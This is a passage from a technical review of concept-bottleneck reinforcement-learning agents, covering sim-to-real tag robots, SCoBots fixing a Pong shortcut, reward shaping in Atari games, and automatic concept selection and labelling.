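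Correct edits would not have revealed the difference, because the whitened model and the one with the information penalty were both right 96% of the time when given the true concepts. The tag experiment included correcting concepts and forcing some to fixed values, but not this random-concept test on the policy with a residual channel.

### From simulation to real robots

An oracle corrected every wrong concept at every step. The table shows how often the defenders won, along with the results of an ordinary policy that has no concepts.

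| Game | Ordinary policy | Without a residual channel: no edits | Without a residual channel: edits | With a residual channel: no edits | With a residual channel: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two against two, simulated | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| Three against three, simulated | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| Five against five, simulated | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| Two against two, real robots | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

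In simulation, the concepts helped a great deal during training, but correcting them afterwards added little, and none of the gains from edits was statistically significant. With two robots on each team, the policy without a residual channel predicted the attackers' strategy incorrectly only 7% of the time, and its typical error in the angle to an opponent was about 18 degrees, so the oracle had few serious mistakes to fix.

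The researchers then ran the policies trained in simulation on four small wheeled robots, without further training, on a floor about 1.8 metres square. Cameras tracked the robots and supplied their positions and orientations. The real robots accelerated, moved and responded to commands differently from the simulated ones. Tagged robots also had to drive off the floor, rather than vanish as they did in simulation, so they were in the way for a while.

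Agents trained in simulation still often fail on real equipment. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that one agent scored far above human level in simulation but 99% below it in the real system. People could still perform the task despite the differences between simulation and the real system, which suggests that a person could often supply the correct concept values when an agent's own estimates fail.

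The estimates of the tag policy without a residual channel failed badly. It now misjudged the attackers' strategy 53% of the time, and its typical error in the angle to an opponent rose to about 107 degrees. Always answering "straight ahead" would do about as well if opponents were equally likely to be in any direction. Its estimate of Target was wrong 92% of the time. Random guesses between the two attackers would be wrong about half the time, so something must have pushed this estimate consistently towards the wrong opponent. The policy with a residual channel was wrong about Target only 13% of the time on the same robots.

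The defenders won five of 20 games with these estimates and 19 with the oracle's values. This was the only statistically significant effect of editing all the concepts. It is a large effect, but with only 20 games, the 95% confidence interval for the edited win rate is wide, from about 75% to nearly 100%.

When the oracle corrects every concept and there is no residual channel, the decision head receives nothing from the concept predictor. The result therefore shows that the head still worked on the real robots and that the failure lay earlier in the network, as Zabounidis and colleagues also conclude. They suggest that the corrected defenders won more often on the real floor than in simulation because the real attackers could not move or turn as fast.

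This result is weaker evidence that a person could rescue a failing robot. The oracle supplied up to 13 numbers for each robot at every step, which no operator could do by hand. A program could do it, but that program could also replace the concept predictor altogether. The network's input already included the cameras' measurements of every robot's position and direction, but the network lost information from them. The program could calculate the angles and distances from the same measurements with simple geometry.

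The ordinary policy lost little performance when moved to real robots because it had never learned to respond to its opponents. It drove in circles and constantly tried to tag. It won more real games this way than the unedited concept policies did, but each policy played only 20 games, so the differences may be due to chance.

### Why the residual channel cannot take all the blame

The policy with a residual channel won two of its 20 real games without edits and none with edits. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the channel carried information from the unfamiliar observations to the head, where no edit could correct it. This fits the warnings about residual channels in image classifiers, but the comparison can't isolate the channel's effect, because this policy also lacked the Orientation and Position concepts and the oracle could correct only the other three.

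Partial edits of the policy *without* a residual channel help to separate the two explanations.

| Concepts corrected | Simulated games won | Real games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 84% | 20% |
| Orientation and Position | 78% | 80% |
| All except Strategy | 81% | 60% |
| All five | 84% | 95% |

Correcting Range, Strategy and Target did not help this policy on the real robots either. It won 20% of its games with the corrections and 25% without them. Correcting the same three concepts also failed to improve the policy with a residual channel. Where corrections did help, most of the improvement came from Orientation and Position, which the policy with the residual channel did not have. The experiment did not include a policy with all five concepts and a residual channel, which would show how much harm the channel itself does.

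The residual channel also helped in simulation. With two robots a side, a policy with only Range, Strategy and Target won 23% of games without the channel and 51% with it. But the 51% is an average over training runs that differed widely, and with five robots a side the policy with a channel did no better than the ordinary one. Naming the missing information was the better remedy here, as it made the information available to the head and open to correction.

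In the real games, correcting only Orientation and Position gave a win rate of 80%, but correcting Range and Target as well surprisingly gave only 60%. If each figure comes from 20 games, as in the main experiment, the difference is four games and could easily be chance.

When the oracle corrected Range and Target but not Strategy, the network's estimates of Strategy got worse. Zabounidis and colleagues offer an explanation that applies only to agents. The corrections changed how the robots moved and therefore what they observed, and the network had to estimate the attackers' strategy from those observations. In a classifier, a partial edit can do harm by removing one of two mistakes that had cancelled out, but it cannot change the estimates of the other concepts unless the model uses the edited values to compute them. The researchers add that robots with only Orientation and Position corrected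 collided with the attackers more often, which made the attackers easier to tag. Accidental collisions may therefore account for some of the 80%.

### Forcing a value to see what the robots do

The researchers tested whether each concept affects behaviour in the way its name suggests, since a higher win rate does not show this. In simulation, they forced single concepts to fixed values, whether or not those values were true, and observed how the defenders that had no residual channel behaved.

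They first fixed Strategy for whole games with three robots a side and averaged the defenders' positions over 100 games. When Strategy was set to an attack along the left, the defenders moved left to intercept it, and when it was set to the right, they moved right. They then forced Range to 1, which made a defender much more likely to attempt a tag. An operator who knew only the concepts' names could have predicted both results.

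The test of Target is less informative. Forcing both defenders to have the same target lowered their win rate over 1,000 games, as expected if both chased one attacker and left the other free. But disrupting almost any useful value would lower the win rate. Tracking which attacker each defender chased would have directly tested whether the name "Target" is accurate.

Forcing values also requires more caution in agents than in classifiers. In a real game, the attackers' movements match their strategy. If an operator fixes Strategy at "left" while the attackers come from the right, the head receives a combination that may have been rare in training, and keeps receiving it as the game moves further from the games it was trained on. The defenders still moved sensibly, which counts in this policy's favour, but the averages do not show how they behaved in individual games.

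### Edits that test for teamwork

*Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, by Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, uses edits to diagnose a trained team's behaviour rather than correct it. The method overwrites everything an agent estimates about its teammate with uninformative values. If the team's reward falls, the agent was using information about the teammate, and if the reward stays the same, the agent was working independently. Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives the detailed results.

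One test used a game in which two agents cook and deliver tomato soup. Each side of the kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools, so the agents could share the work or ignore each other. In one trained pair, the first agent carried tomatoes to the pot while the second fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Overwriting their estimates of each other made the reward collapse. Another pair worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same edits didn't lower its reward.

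The effect of the edits also varied by kitchen. In one, a counter divided the room so that neither agent could make soup without items from the other, and the edits reduced the reward to almost nothing for every pair. In two others, where passing items across the counter was faster but not necessary, the reward also fell, but not to zero.

Grupen then overwrote one concept at a time in the pairs that cooperated. Only overwriting the teammate's orientation affected the reward. An unfamiliar value might disrupt a network regardless of its meaning, so Grupen repeated the edit with values the network typically produced and with values it rarely produced. The reward fell in both cases. New agents trained without an orientation concept came to depend on another single clue, whether the teammate was holding soup. Grupen concludes that such teams settle on narrow conventions, which may be why they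 often work poorly with new partners.

Leakage could also explain why one concept mattered so much. The agents trained jointly, so the value called "orientation" may have carried other information about the teammate, such as what it was about to do. Grupen checked for leakage by supplying the true value of every concept at every step. The reward fell slightly, which suggests a little leakage. But that check used agents from a different game, so it does not settle what information "orientation" carried in the kitchen game.

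Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself shows whether it contributes to the team. These edits reduced reward sharply when both cooks were productive and had no effect when one cook stood still for the whole game. The drop was small in a third pair, where only one cook was productive but both used the same space.

The same method can identify agents' roles. In a game of capture the flag, Grupen applied it to the two agents on the red team during training. Edits to one agent lowered the reward only when they concerned the agent itself, its own flag or one particular opponent, which suggested that it was a defender. The other agent depended on both flags and on every other agent, which suggested that it was an attacker. A recording of a game confirmed both roles.

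Two later studies show how much the effect can vary between concepts. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a team of three StarCraft units that won every game against five opponents. The concepts had no names during training, and the researchers labelled them afterwards by the part of the observation each helped to reconstruct. When the researchers fixed one concept as absent, the team lost all ten test games if the concept tracked a certain enemy or the unit's own state, but still won 90% if it was either of the two teammate concepts. With only ten games, 90% is hard to tell from 100%. Since a fixed value is bound to be wrong some of the time, these results show which concepts the team used but not whether the labels describe them well.

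How often a concept is active is a poor predictor of its importance. *Prism* replaced the moves its Go-playing agent made under one concept with random legal moves. The win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%, although the concept was active in only 15.4% of positions. Doing the same for the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points.

Such tests are harder to interpret when agents affect each other through a shared environment. Grupen's last example is the game Clean Up, in which agents earn rewards by picking apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Edits to the agents' concepts tended to lower the rewards of agents 1 and 2 together, as if the two were cooperating. To check this, Grupen used a regression to link each edit to a few others with similar effects. The regression showed no link between the two agents' estimates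 of each other, but it did link agent 1's concepts of the nearest pollution and the direction agent 4 was facing.

Recordings showed how this pattern arose. Agent 4 regularly left its patch to clean the river, and agent 1 used both concepts to judge when to move in and take the apples that grew there. Overwriting either concept disrupted this routine and sent agent 1 into agent 2's path. Agent 2 therefore lost reward because of an edit to agent 1's estimate of agent 4, although its own concepts were unchanged.

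## Removing a misleading concept from a Pong player

The robots that played tag failed because their concept estimates were wrong. An agent can also fail when every estimate is right if it bases its decisions on the wrong concept. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found this fault in agents that play Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. They fixed it by removing the misleading concept and retraining the agents.

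### From objects to a decision tree

The researchers call their agents Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, because information passes through one bottleneck after another. The first bottleneck lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as category, size, colour, and current and previous position. Fixed functions then turn these properties into the second bottleneck, a set of relations such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one object. The decision head uses the relations to choose an action, and it can also receive the object properties.

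The decision head starts as a small network with two layers of 64 units, which learns by playing 20 million frames of a game. An algorithm called VIPER then fits a decision tree to the network's choices. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a skiing game, for example, one branch steers right if the signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

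Relations are especially useful to a tree because each question tests only one number. If the tree receives the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, it can decide with one question whether to move up. If it receives only the two heights, it needs many questions to cover the possible combinations. When the researchers removed the relations, the tree agents got worse on six of nine games. Agents that kept the network got noticeably worse on only one, because a network can compute distances itself.

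Because the functions are fixed, training can't make a distance encode information about something else. SCoBots also have no residual channel, but one accurate concept can still be a very good predictor of another.

### The wrong paddle

When the researchers read the tree of a Pong agent, they found a decision that depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the opponent's height and the ball's height had a correlation of 99.6%.

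As a rough estimate, a prediction of the ball's height from the opponent's height will typically be off by about 4 pixels, assuming the ball's height varies evenly over the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it will usually still hit the ball. The correlation between the two heights is probably lower in skilled play, since a winning shot is one that the opponent fails to reach.

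The shortcut is not leakage, because the value for the opponent's height contains only the opponent's true height. The connection between that height and the ball is part of the game, so a leakage measurement would not detect it.

To confirm what they had read in the tree, the researchers tested the trained agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent still plays but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents that learn from pixels fell to the level of random play, which loses a normal game by 20.7 points on average. A game ends when one side reaches 21. In another version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. This is a cleaner test because a missing object is an unfamiliar input that could disrupt an agent for other reasons.

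The tree contained a clue that did not show up in importance maps, a common method of explaining deep agents. These maps highlight the parts of the picture that affect a decision. They had marked the ball and both paddles, so anyone looking at them would have concluded that the deep agents were tracking the ball sensibly.

### What removal changes

The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that could see the opponent. The difference is well within the variation between training runs. The new agents could also play when the opponent was invisible.

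That last result was guaranteed once the agents had learned to play at all, because hiding an object they never receive doesn't change their input. It is more informative that removing the opponent didn't hurt their performance in the ordinary game. They could win with steep shots that the opponent had trouble catching, wherever it stood. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another Pong agent that constantly checked the opponent's paddle and the scoreboard, although it needed neither to beat an opponent that always follows the same rule. The opponent's position would be more useful against a person, and an agent might lose points without it.

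Removing a concept changes what an agent can learn, whereas an edit like those in the tag experiment changes one decision of a trained agent. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 100, the ball is at 140 and the opponent has stopped at 60. The original agent moves down, towards the opponent's height, and misses the ball. An oracle edit can't help, because 60 is the opponent's true height. A person could enter the false value 140 to make the agent move up, but they would have to keep doing so while the opponent stood still, and the agent would still depend on the opponent. Removing the concept requires training a new agent, which then can't use the opponent in any decision.

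Removing the whole object, as Delfosse and colleagues did in their experiment, is safer than blocking only the distance between the two paddles, which they suggest a user could do. A network that still receives both positions could recalculate this distance.

Removing too many concepts can lower an agent's score. For each game, the researchers removed whatever they considered unimportant. In Boxing, this included the boxers' previous positions, speed and velocity, and the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0, perhaps because the agent could no longer tell how its opponent was moving. The Pong agents also lost some colours, relations and redundant actions, but only removing the opponent from their concepts can explain why they stopped depending on it.

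### When the reward is wrong

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys. SCoBots had the concepts they needed for the rescue, including the positions of the mother, the joey and the monkeys. They still stayed on the bottom floor and fought because fighting earned more points. Removing the monkeys from the concepts would not have made the rescue more rewarding, and it would have made the monkeys harder to avoid.

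The researchers instead used the concepts to write an additional reward. Its general form is

extra reward = Σ αᵢ × gᵢ

where gᵢ is the value of a relation and αᵢ is a weight that the designer chooses. For Kangaroo, their program rewarded the agent for moving left on some floors and right on others, and for moving up. This amounts to giving it directions to the joey. With the extra reward, the agents completed the level every time, while the deep agents and the SCoBots without guidance did not.

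The guided agents also scored more points, 4,050 compared with 2,777, which seems to conflict with the claim that fighting earns more. A later study by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, helps explain this. It tested deep agents trained for ten times as many frames. One scored 13,525 in the ordinary game but zero after the researchers removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. Human players improved from 460 to 2,431 when these dangers were removed. Longer training had apparently made the agent much better at fighting without teaching it to climb.

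A reward built from named concepts can go wrong too. In the skiing game, the agent should pass between pairs of flags, but it receives the reward for doing so only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for being close to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. The final agents averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for unguided SCoBots and −4,336 for a human player.

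Another way to repair the Pong agent was to give it an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. The researchers added this reward mainly to help the agent learn faster. An untrained agent wins a point only about once every 2,230 steps, and the new reward reduced this interval to about 820. The researchers observed, without giving scores, that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either. This approach leaves the opponent's position available to the agent, which would help in a game where it matters.

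### Nine games

The table compares the average scores of deep agents and SCoBots. "Guided" SCoBots had some concepts removed and, in certain games, an extra reward.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
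| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots at least match deep agents in every game. This is broadly true of the unguided SCoBots, but the guided ones did clearly worse in Boxing.

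The deep agents were also fairly weak baselines. On an older version of the games with somewhat different settings, the researchers' own deep agents averaged 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. The paper has no SCoBots results for that version, so SCoBots' advantage in these two games may depend on the settings. Each average comes from only three training runs, and some runs differed greatly. In Skiing, the standard deviation for the unguided agents was more than 10,000 points.

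### Easier than a real screen

The SCoBots agents got the objects' positions from OCAtari, a program that reads them from the game's memory, so they did not have to recognise the objects in the picture. The experiment therefore mostly bypasses perception, the step that failed when the tag robots moved to a real floor.

*PoE-World* (2025), a separate project, had to correct OCAtari's object data for Pong, which missed some objects and misplaced the outlines of others. These errors may be relevant to why the shortcut arose. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents preferred the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, but this would not affect an agent that gets its data from memory unless OCAtari also lost track of the ball at times.

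To imitate a less reliable detector, the researchers trained agents with 5% of detections missing and random position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but the test used only the network versions, not the decision trees that a person can read. A real detector's mistakes also tend to last longer than these random ones.

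Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that replacing OCAtari with a learned detector after training lowers performance. Training the agent with such a detector from the start, as in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), gives better results. In some games, the agent also needs concepts that a list of objects doesn't provide, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man.

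The "experts" who guided the agents were the researchers themselves, who decided which concepts to remove and wrote the extra rewards. They did find a previously unknown fault, which is good evidence that the trees are useful to people who understand the system. The experiment doesn't show whether other users would notice such a fault or know how to repair it. Raman and colleagues later tried to automate the choice of which concepts to remove, in Pong and other games.

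### Later tests of the shortcut

Researchers from the same Darmstadt group have since repeated the Pong test with other agents. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, compared agents that receive object positions as numbers to agents that see the screen with everything except the objects blacked out. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested several deep agents against the opponent that stops moving. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it helps to measure every position from the agent's own paddle instead of from a corner of the screen. The table shows some of their results, with a dash where a study gives no score.

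| Study | What the agent receives | Ordinary game | Opponent hidden | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Object positions | 21 | −20.9 | −21 |
| April 2025 | Screen with only the objects visible | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| April 2025 | Whole screen | 21 | – | −4.4 |
| May 2025 | Whole screen (PPO) | 18 | – | −15 |
| May 2025 | Whole screen (IMPALA) | 9 | – | 6 |
| October 2026 | Object positions, measured from the screen | 18 | −19 | – |
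| October 2026 | Object positions, measured from the agent's paddle | 18 | 18 | – |
| October 2026 | Whole screen | 17 | 17 | – |

The fault clearly recurs in agents that receive object positions in the usual form. Results for agents that see the whole screen are mixed. In 2024 their play collapsed when the opponent was hidden, but in 2026 they played as well as they did with it visible. The reason for the difference is unclear. An agent trained with the IMPALA learning method, which also had a more complex network than the one trained with PPO, lost little performance when the opponent stopped moving. Whether a deep agent learns the shortcut therefore seems to depend on details of its design and training.

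The stationary opponent does not make the game harder for people. In the May 2025 study, human beginners lost by an average of 15.2 points in the ordinary game and 12.2 in the modified one. Across all the modified games, the SCoBots in that study lost about 20% of their performance, less than the other agents. But object-based agents still did badly after many changes to gameplay.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues argue that their masked screens make symbolic concepts unnecessary for fixing the Pong problem. They suggest that their networks favour nearby objects, and the ball comes close enough to bounce off the agent's paddle. But masking helped less in the May study, where the same kind of agent's score fell from 18 to 12 when the opponent stopped moving. Masking also helped inconsistently across games. And if an agent without named concepts learns some other shortcut, a person has nothing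 to inspect or remove.

Measuring positions from the agent's paddle prevented the collapse without removing the opponent. The comparison is fairly clean because the two agents had the same network and differed only in how they received the positions. With a different type of network, the relative positions also prevented the collapse, but the score in the ordinary game was 13 instead of 18. These agents, like SCoBots, had near-perfect object data.

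It is not obvious why relative positions helped. The 2024 SCoBots also received the distances from their own paddle to the ball and to the opponent, and they still followed the opponent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that describing a game in terms of objects does not break the correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle, and proposes that agents learn a causal model of the game. Any agent that still receives the opponent's position could learn to depend on it, so a designer who keeps that concept would have to repeat the test after each round of training.

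## Choosing and labelling the concepts an agent uses

An operator can edit only the concepts on an agent's list. Delfosse and colleagues could repair their Pong agents because the list included the opponent's paddle as a separate concept. Zabounidis and colleagues' tag robots gained most from corrections to two concepts that one of the policies lacked. In both projects, the researchers wrote the list by hand.

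Someone must also supply the true values of the concepts for the states an agent meets in training. To save work, researchers have tried selecting concepts automatically from many candidates and labelling only a few states. Others let the agent form its own concepts and try to name them afterwards. What edits can achieve depends a good deal on the approach.

### Which concepts a decision needs

Raman and colleagues start from the idea that a concept matters if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. Without red_light, the driving agent can't tell a crossing where it should brake from one where it should drive on. It would also confuse many states if it had no concept for the colour of the car behind, but those states would usually call for the same action.

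The smallest example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays. It earns a point for every step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The agent may use only one of two concepts: whether the state's number is even, or whether it is divisible by 3.

Knowing whether the state's number is even is enough for the agent to act perfectly. It stays in an odd state and moves from an even one, since both neighbours of an even state are odd. With the other concept, the agent can recognise state 3 but can't distinguish between states 1, 2 and 4. It should stay in state 1 and leave states 2 and 4, but it has to take the same action in all three, so its best plan is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3. If every starting state is equally likely and each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before, the average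 return is 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

Larger problems need a measure of how much a confusion costs. Let Q(s, a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q for any action:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

In the ring, staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, while moving is worth 9.1 and 9. The distance between the two states is therefore 1.9. States 1 and 3 are at distance 0, so treating them as the same state loses no value. The selection error of a concept list, ε, is the largest distance between any two states that the list fails to distinguish. It is 0 for "even" and 1.9 for "divisible by 3".

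This measure is stricter than the original test. The best action may be the same one step from the goal as ten steps away, even though the two states have very different values. A list can therefore have a large ε without causing any mistakes.

A concept list is a case of what the theory of reinforcement learning calls a state abstraction, a rule that groups states so that an agent can treat each group as one. Raman and colleagues use an existing theorem about abstractions to limit how much return an agent can lose by relying on the list:

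lost return ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the ring. The formula gives a limit of 380 on the loss from "divisible by 3", although no agent can earn more than 10 in that world and the true loss is at most 0.9. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the limit is 20,000ε. If an agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, its return can't exceed 100, so the limit is uninformative unless ε is below 0.005. The theorem confirms that a list with no selection error causes no loss, but a designer can't use it to judge whether a list with some error is good enough.

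### Selecting the list automatically

Raman and colleagues propose an algorithm called decision-relevant selection (DRS), which requires an agent already trained without concepts. They record the states this agent reaches and train a second network to estimate Q. DRS then picks a fixed number of concepts that minimize the total distance between the pairs of states they fail to distinguish. The chosen concepts must also distinguish at least 75% of the pairs in which the trained agent acts differently, or slightly fewer if 75% is impossible.

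Selecting the concepts took less than ten minutes in every task, partly because agents visit few of the possible combinations of concepts. In Pong, which had 228 candidate concepts, 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951 distinct combinations.

Raman and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the list with the smallest possible ε if it distinguishes the most distant pairs first. They dropped this rule in their experiments because it lowered the return in CartPole, a task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested, which may accept one serious confusion to avoid many minor ones.

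DRS nonetheless chose useful lists. The researchers kept a quarter of the candidates in each task, gave the agents true concept values, and compared DRS with three simpler rules, such as picking concepts at random or picking those whose values vary most. Agents using DRS's lists earned a higher return than those using the best simple rule, by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world called MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but DRS did poorly in Pong.

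Of the 312 attributes for the bird photographs, DRS picked the same 112 that researchers normally use. This is weaker evidence for the method, because the simple rule based on variation picked the same ones.

A set of concepts can be enough for an agent to act well but leave out concepts an operator needs for editing. In MiniGrid, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, DRS kept 11 of the 44 candidate concepts. It kept most of the directions the agent can face, which the simpler rules had left out, but no concept for which column the key or the door is in. The agent may not need that information, but without it an operator who sees the agent heading for the wrong column has no value to correct.

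Automatic selection also does little to prevent shortcuts like the one in Pong. The candidate concepts for that game include the height of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball so closely that its height distinguishes nearly the same states as the ball's height. DRS therefore has little basis for choosing the ball's height over the paddle's.

### What a better list does for edits

Raman and colleagues tested how the choice of list affects edits, using agents that made mistakes. They cut training short in three of the four games to produce such agents, but in CartPole the ordinary predictor was already unreliable about velocities. An oracle then corrected a random half of the concepts. Agents with lists from DRS earned more reward than the best alternative in every game, by 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

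These percentages compare different lists after editing, so they don't measure the effect of the edits. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the DRS agent's return by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. If the edits did not make the best alternative worse, the DRS agent was already at least 31% ahead before editing, which accounts for most of its 40% lead.

The paper also proves, under two assumptions, that if one list has a smaller ε than another, its agent will earn at least as much after an oracle has corrected any given share of the concepts. The first assumption is that the list with the smaller ε earns at least as much when all concept values are perfect. The second is that a list that does better at one level of accuracy does better at every lower level, and together the two come close to stating the conclusion.

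The results for Pong seem to violate the second assumption. DRS did poorly there with perfect concept values but was among the best methods with imperfect ones, so the ranking of the lists changed with accuracy. The theorem also only compares lists. It doesn't establish whether correcting a concept raises or lowers an agent's return, so partial edits can still be harmful, like the one with the police officer.

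The Pong result may be partly explained by the trained predictors passing unrounded logits to the decision head, whereas the theory treats every concept as 0 or 1. A logit for "the ball is moving fast" can also indicate how fast, so the head may be able to distinguish states that have the same true concept values. Some of the return would then depend on this leaked information, which correcting the concepts removes.

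### Labels for a few hundred states

Once the concepts are chosen, the concept predictor needs examples labelled with their true values. The tag robots trained with true values at every step, which requires no human labelling when a simulator can supply them. In the five games that Ye and colleagues studied, this kind of training used between 1 and 15 million labelled states, far more than people could label.

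The LICORICE algorithm divides a small labelling budget over several rounds. In each round, it first runs the current agent and keeps a random sample of the states the agent reaches, usually one in ten, because successive frames are almost identical. The sample contains four to ten times as many states as the round's budget covers, so the algorithm has to choose which ones to label.

It chooses by disagreement. Five concept predictors train separately on the labels collected so far, and each then predicts the concepts of the unlabelled states. For a concept with distinct categories, the score of a state is

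1 − (share of the five predictors that give the most common answer)

If three predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0. The labeller supplies the true values for a batch of the highest-scoring states, the five predictors train again, and the process repeats until the round's budget runs out.

The main concept predictor then trains on all the labels, the decision head learns to act with the predictor frozen, and the next round starts from the improved agent.

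The table gives the number of labelled states and the agent's return as a share of the return achieved with true concept values. DoorKey is a grid world with a key and a door, and in DynamicObstacles the agent must avoid moving balls. The last two columns show the results with labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can interpret pictures.

| Game | Labelled states | States labelled in ordinary joint training | Return, true labels | Return, GPT-4o labels | GPT-4o labels that were wrong |
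|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, from images | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 6% | – |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 83% | 30% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 88% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 22% | 82% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 13% | 87% |

With true labels, LICORICE matched agents that had used thousands of times as many labels. Labelling one state means giving the value of every concept, so the 300 states in DoorKey required 3,600 values and the 5,000 in Pong required 35,000. The true labels came from the games' programs, so the experiment shows how many labels the method needs but not how well people would supply them.

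The most important part of the algorithm varies by game. The return fell to 53% in CartPole with a single round, to 78% in DoorKey without the random sampling, and to 58% in DynamicObstacles without the choice by disagreement, although the training runs behind that last average differed widely. In Pong, simpler ways of using the budget achieved nearly the same return.

### A model as the labeller

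GPT-4o was a usable labeller only in the two grid worlds. In CartPole it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well from four successive frames, but it was poor at estimating how fast they were changing. In Boxing it had to give the players' pixel coordinates, and most of its answers were off by more than five pixels.

The agents learned GPT-4o's labelling mistakes. In DoorKey, GPT-4o got about 30% of the concept values wrong, and the predictor trained on its labels got about 31% wrong. Labelling more states did not reliably help. In Boxing, the return fell from 34% with 1,000 labelled states to 22% with 3,000.

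Faulty labels also affect edits, because they change how the agent learns to use a concept. GPT-4o was wrong about whether the door was open 38% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. If a labeller often labels open doors "closed", the head will learn how to act when it receives "closed" in front of an open door. An operator who then sets the value to "open", in the ordinary sense of the word, may get a response they didn't expect.

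Newer models should label pictures much better. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to label images from four tasks on a real robot arm, such as heating bread and brewing coffee. A language model first proposed concepts, such as whether an object is inside a container, and GPT-5.1 then labelled each concept as present or absent in each image. A small predictor learned from these labels, so the robot runs without GPT-5.1. A decision tree uses the predicted concepts to choose the robot's next skill.

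Wen and colleagues report that this system completed more of the tasks overall than the alternatives they tried, including a vision-language model that chose skills directly. They also describe individual cases in which changing one concept corrected a wrong choice of skill, but they don't report how often such edits succeed.

Leakage is also possible, because part of the training loss rewards concept values that help predict the right skill, and the tree can split each value at any threshold.

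Another response to unreliable labels is to make the agent depend on them less. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot policy to reproduce the concepts supplied by a vision-language model as a side task, and rewarded it for exploring around the objects those concepts describe. The policy tolerated noisy labels and succeeded in 80% of attempts at a task on a real arm. It is robust to wrong labels because it doesn't take the supplied concepts as an input when it chooses an action. For the same reason, overwriting one of those labels would not correct its action.

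### Edits after training on few labels

Ye and colleagues tested edits in every game except Pong. Their predictors were wrong about at most 5% of the values in the three games with distinct categories, so the researchers added mistakes by replacing each value with a random one 20% of the time. They also added random errors to the continuous values in CartPole. These errors lowered the return considerably. An oracle then corrected one concept throughout the game, then two, and so on, starting with those that had helped most when corrected alone. The return rose as the oracle corrected more concepts.

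This is better evidence for steering than a count of changed actions, because correct values improved results over whole episodes. But the test was easy because the head had trained on nearly perfect values, so removing the added noise restored the kind of inputs it had trained on. A head trained on a predictor's real mistakes may instead have adapted to them.

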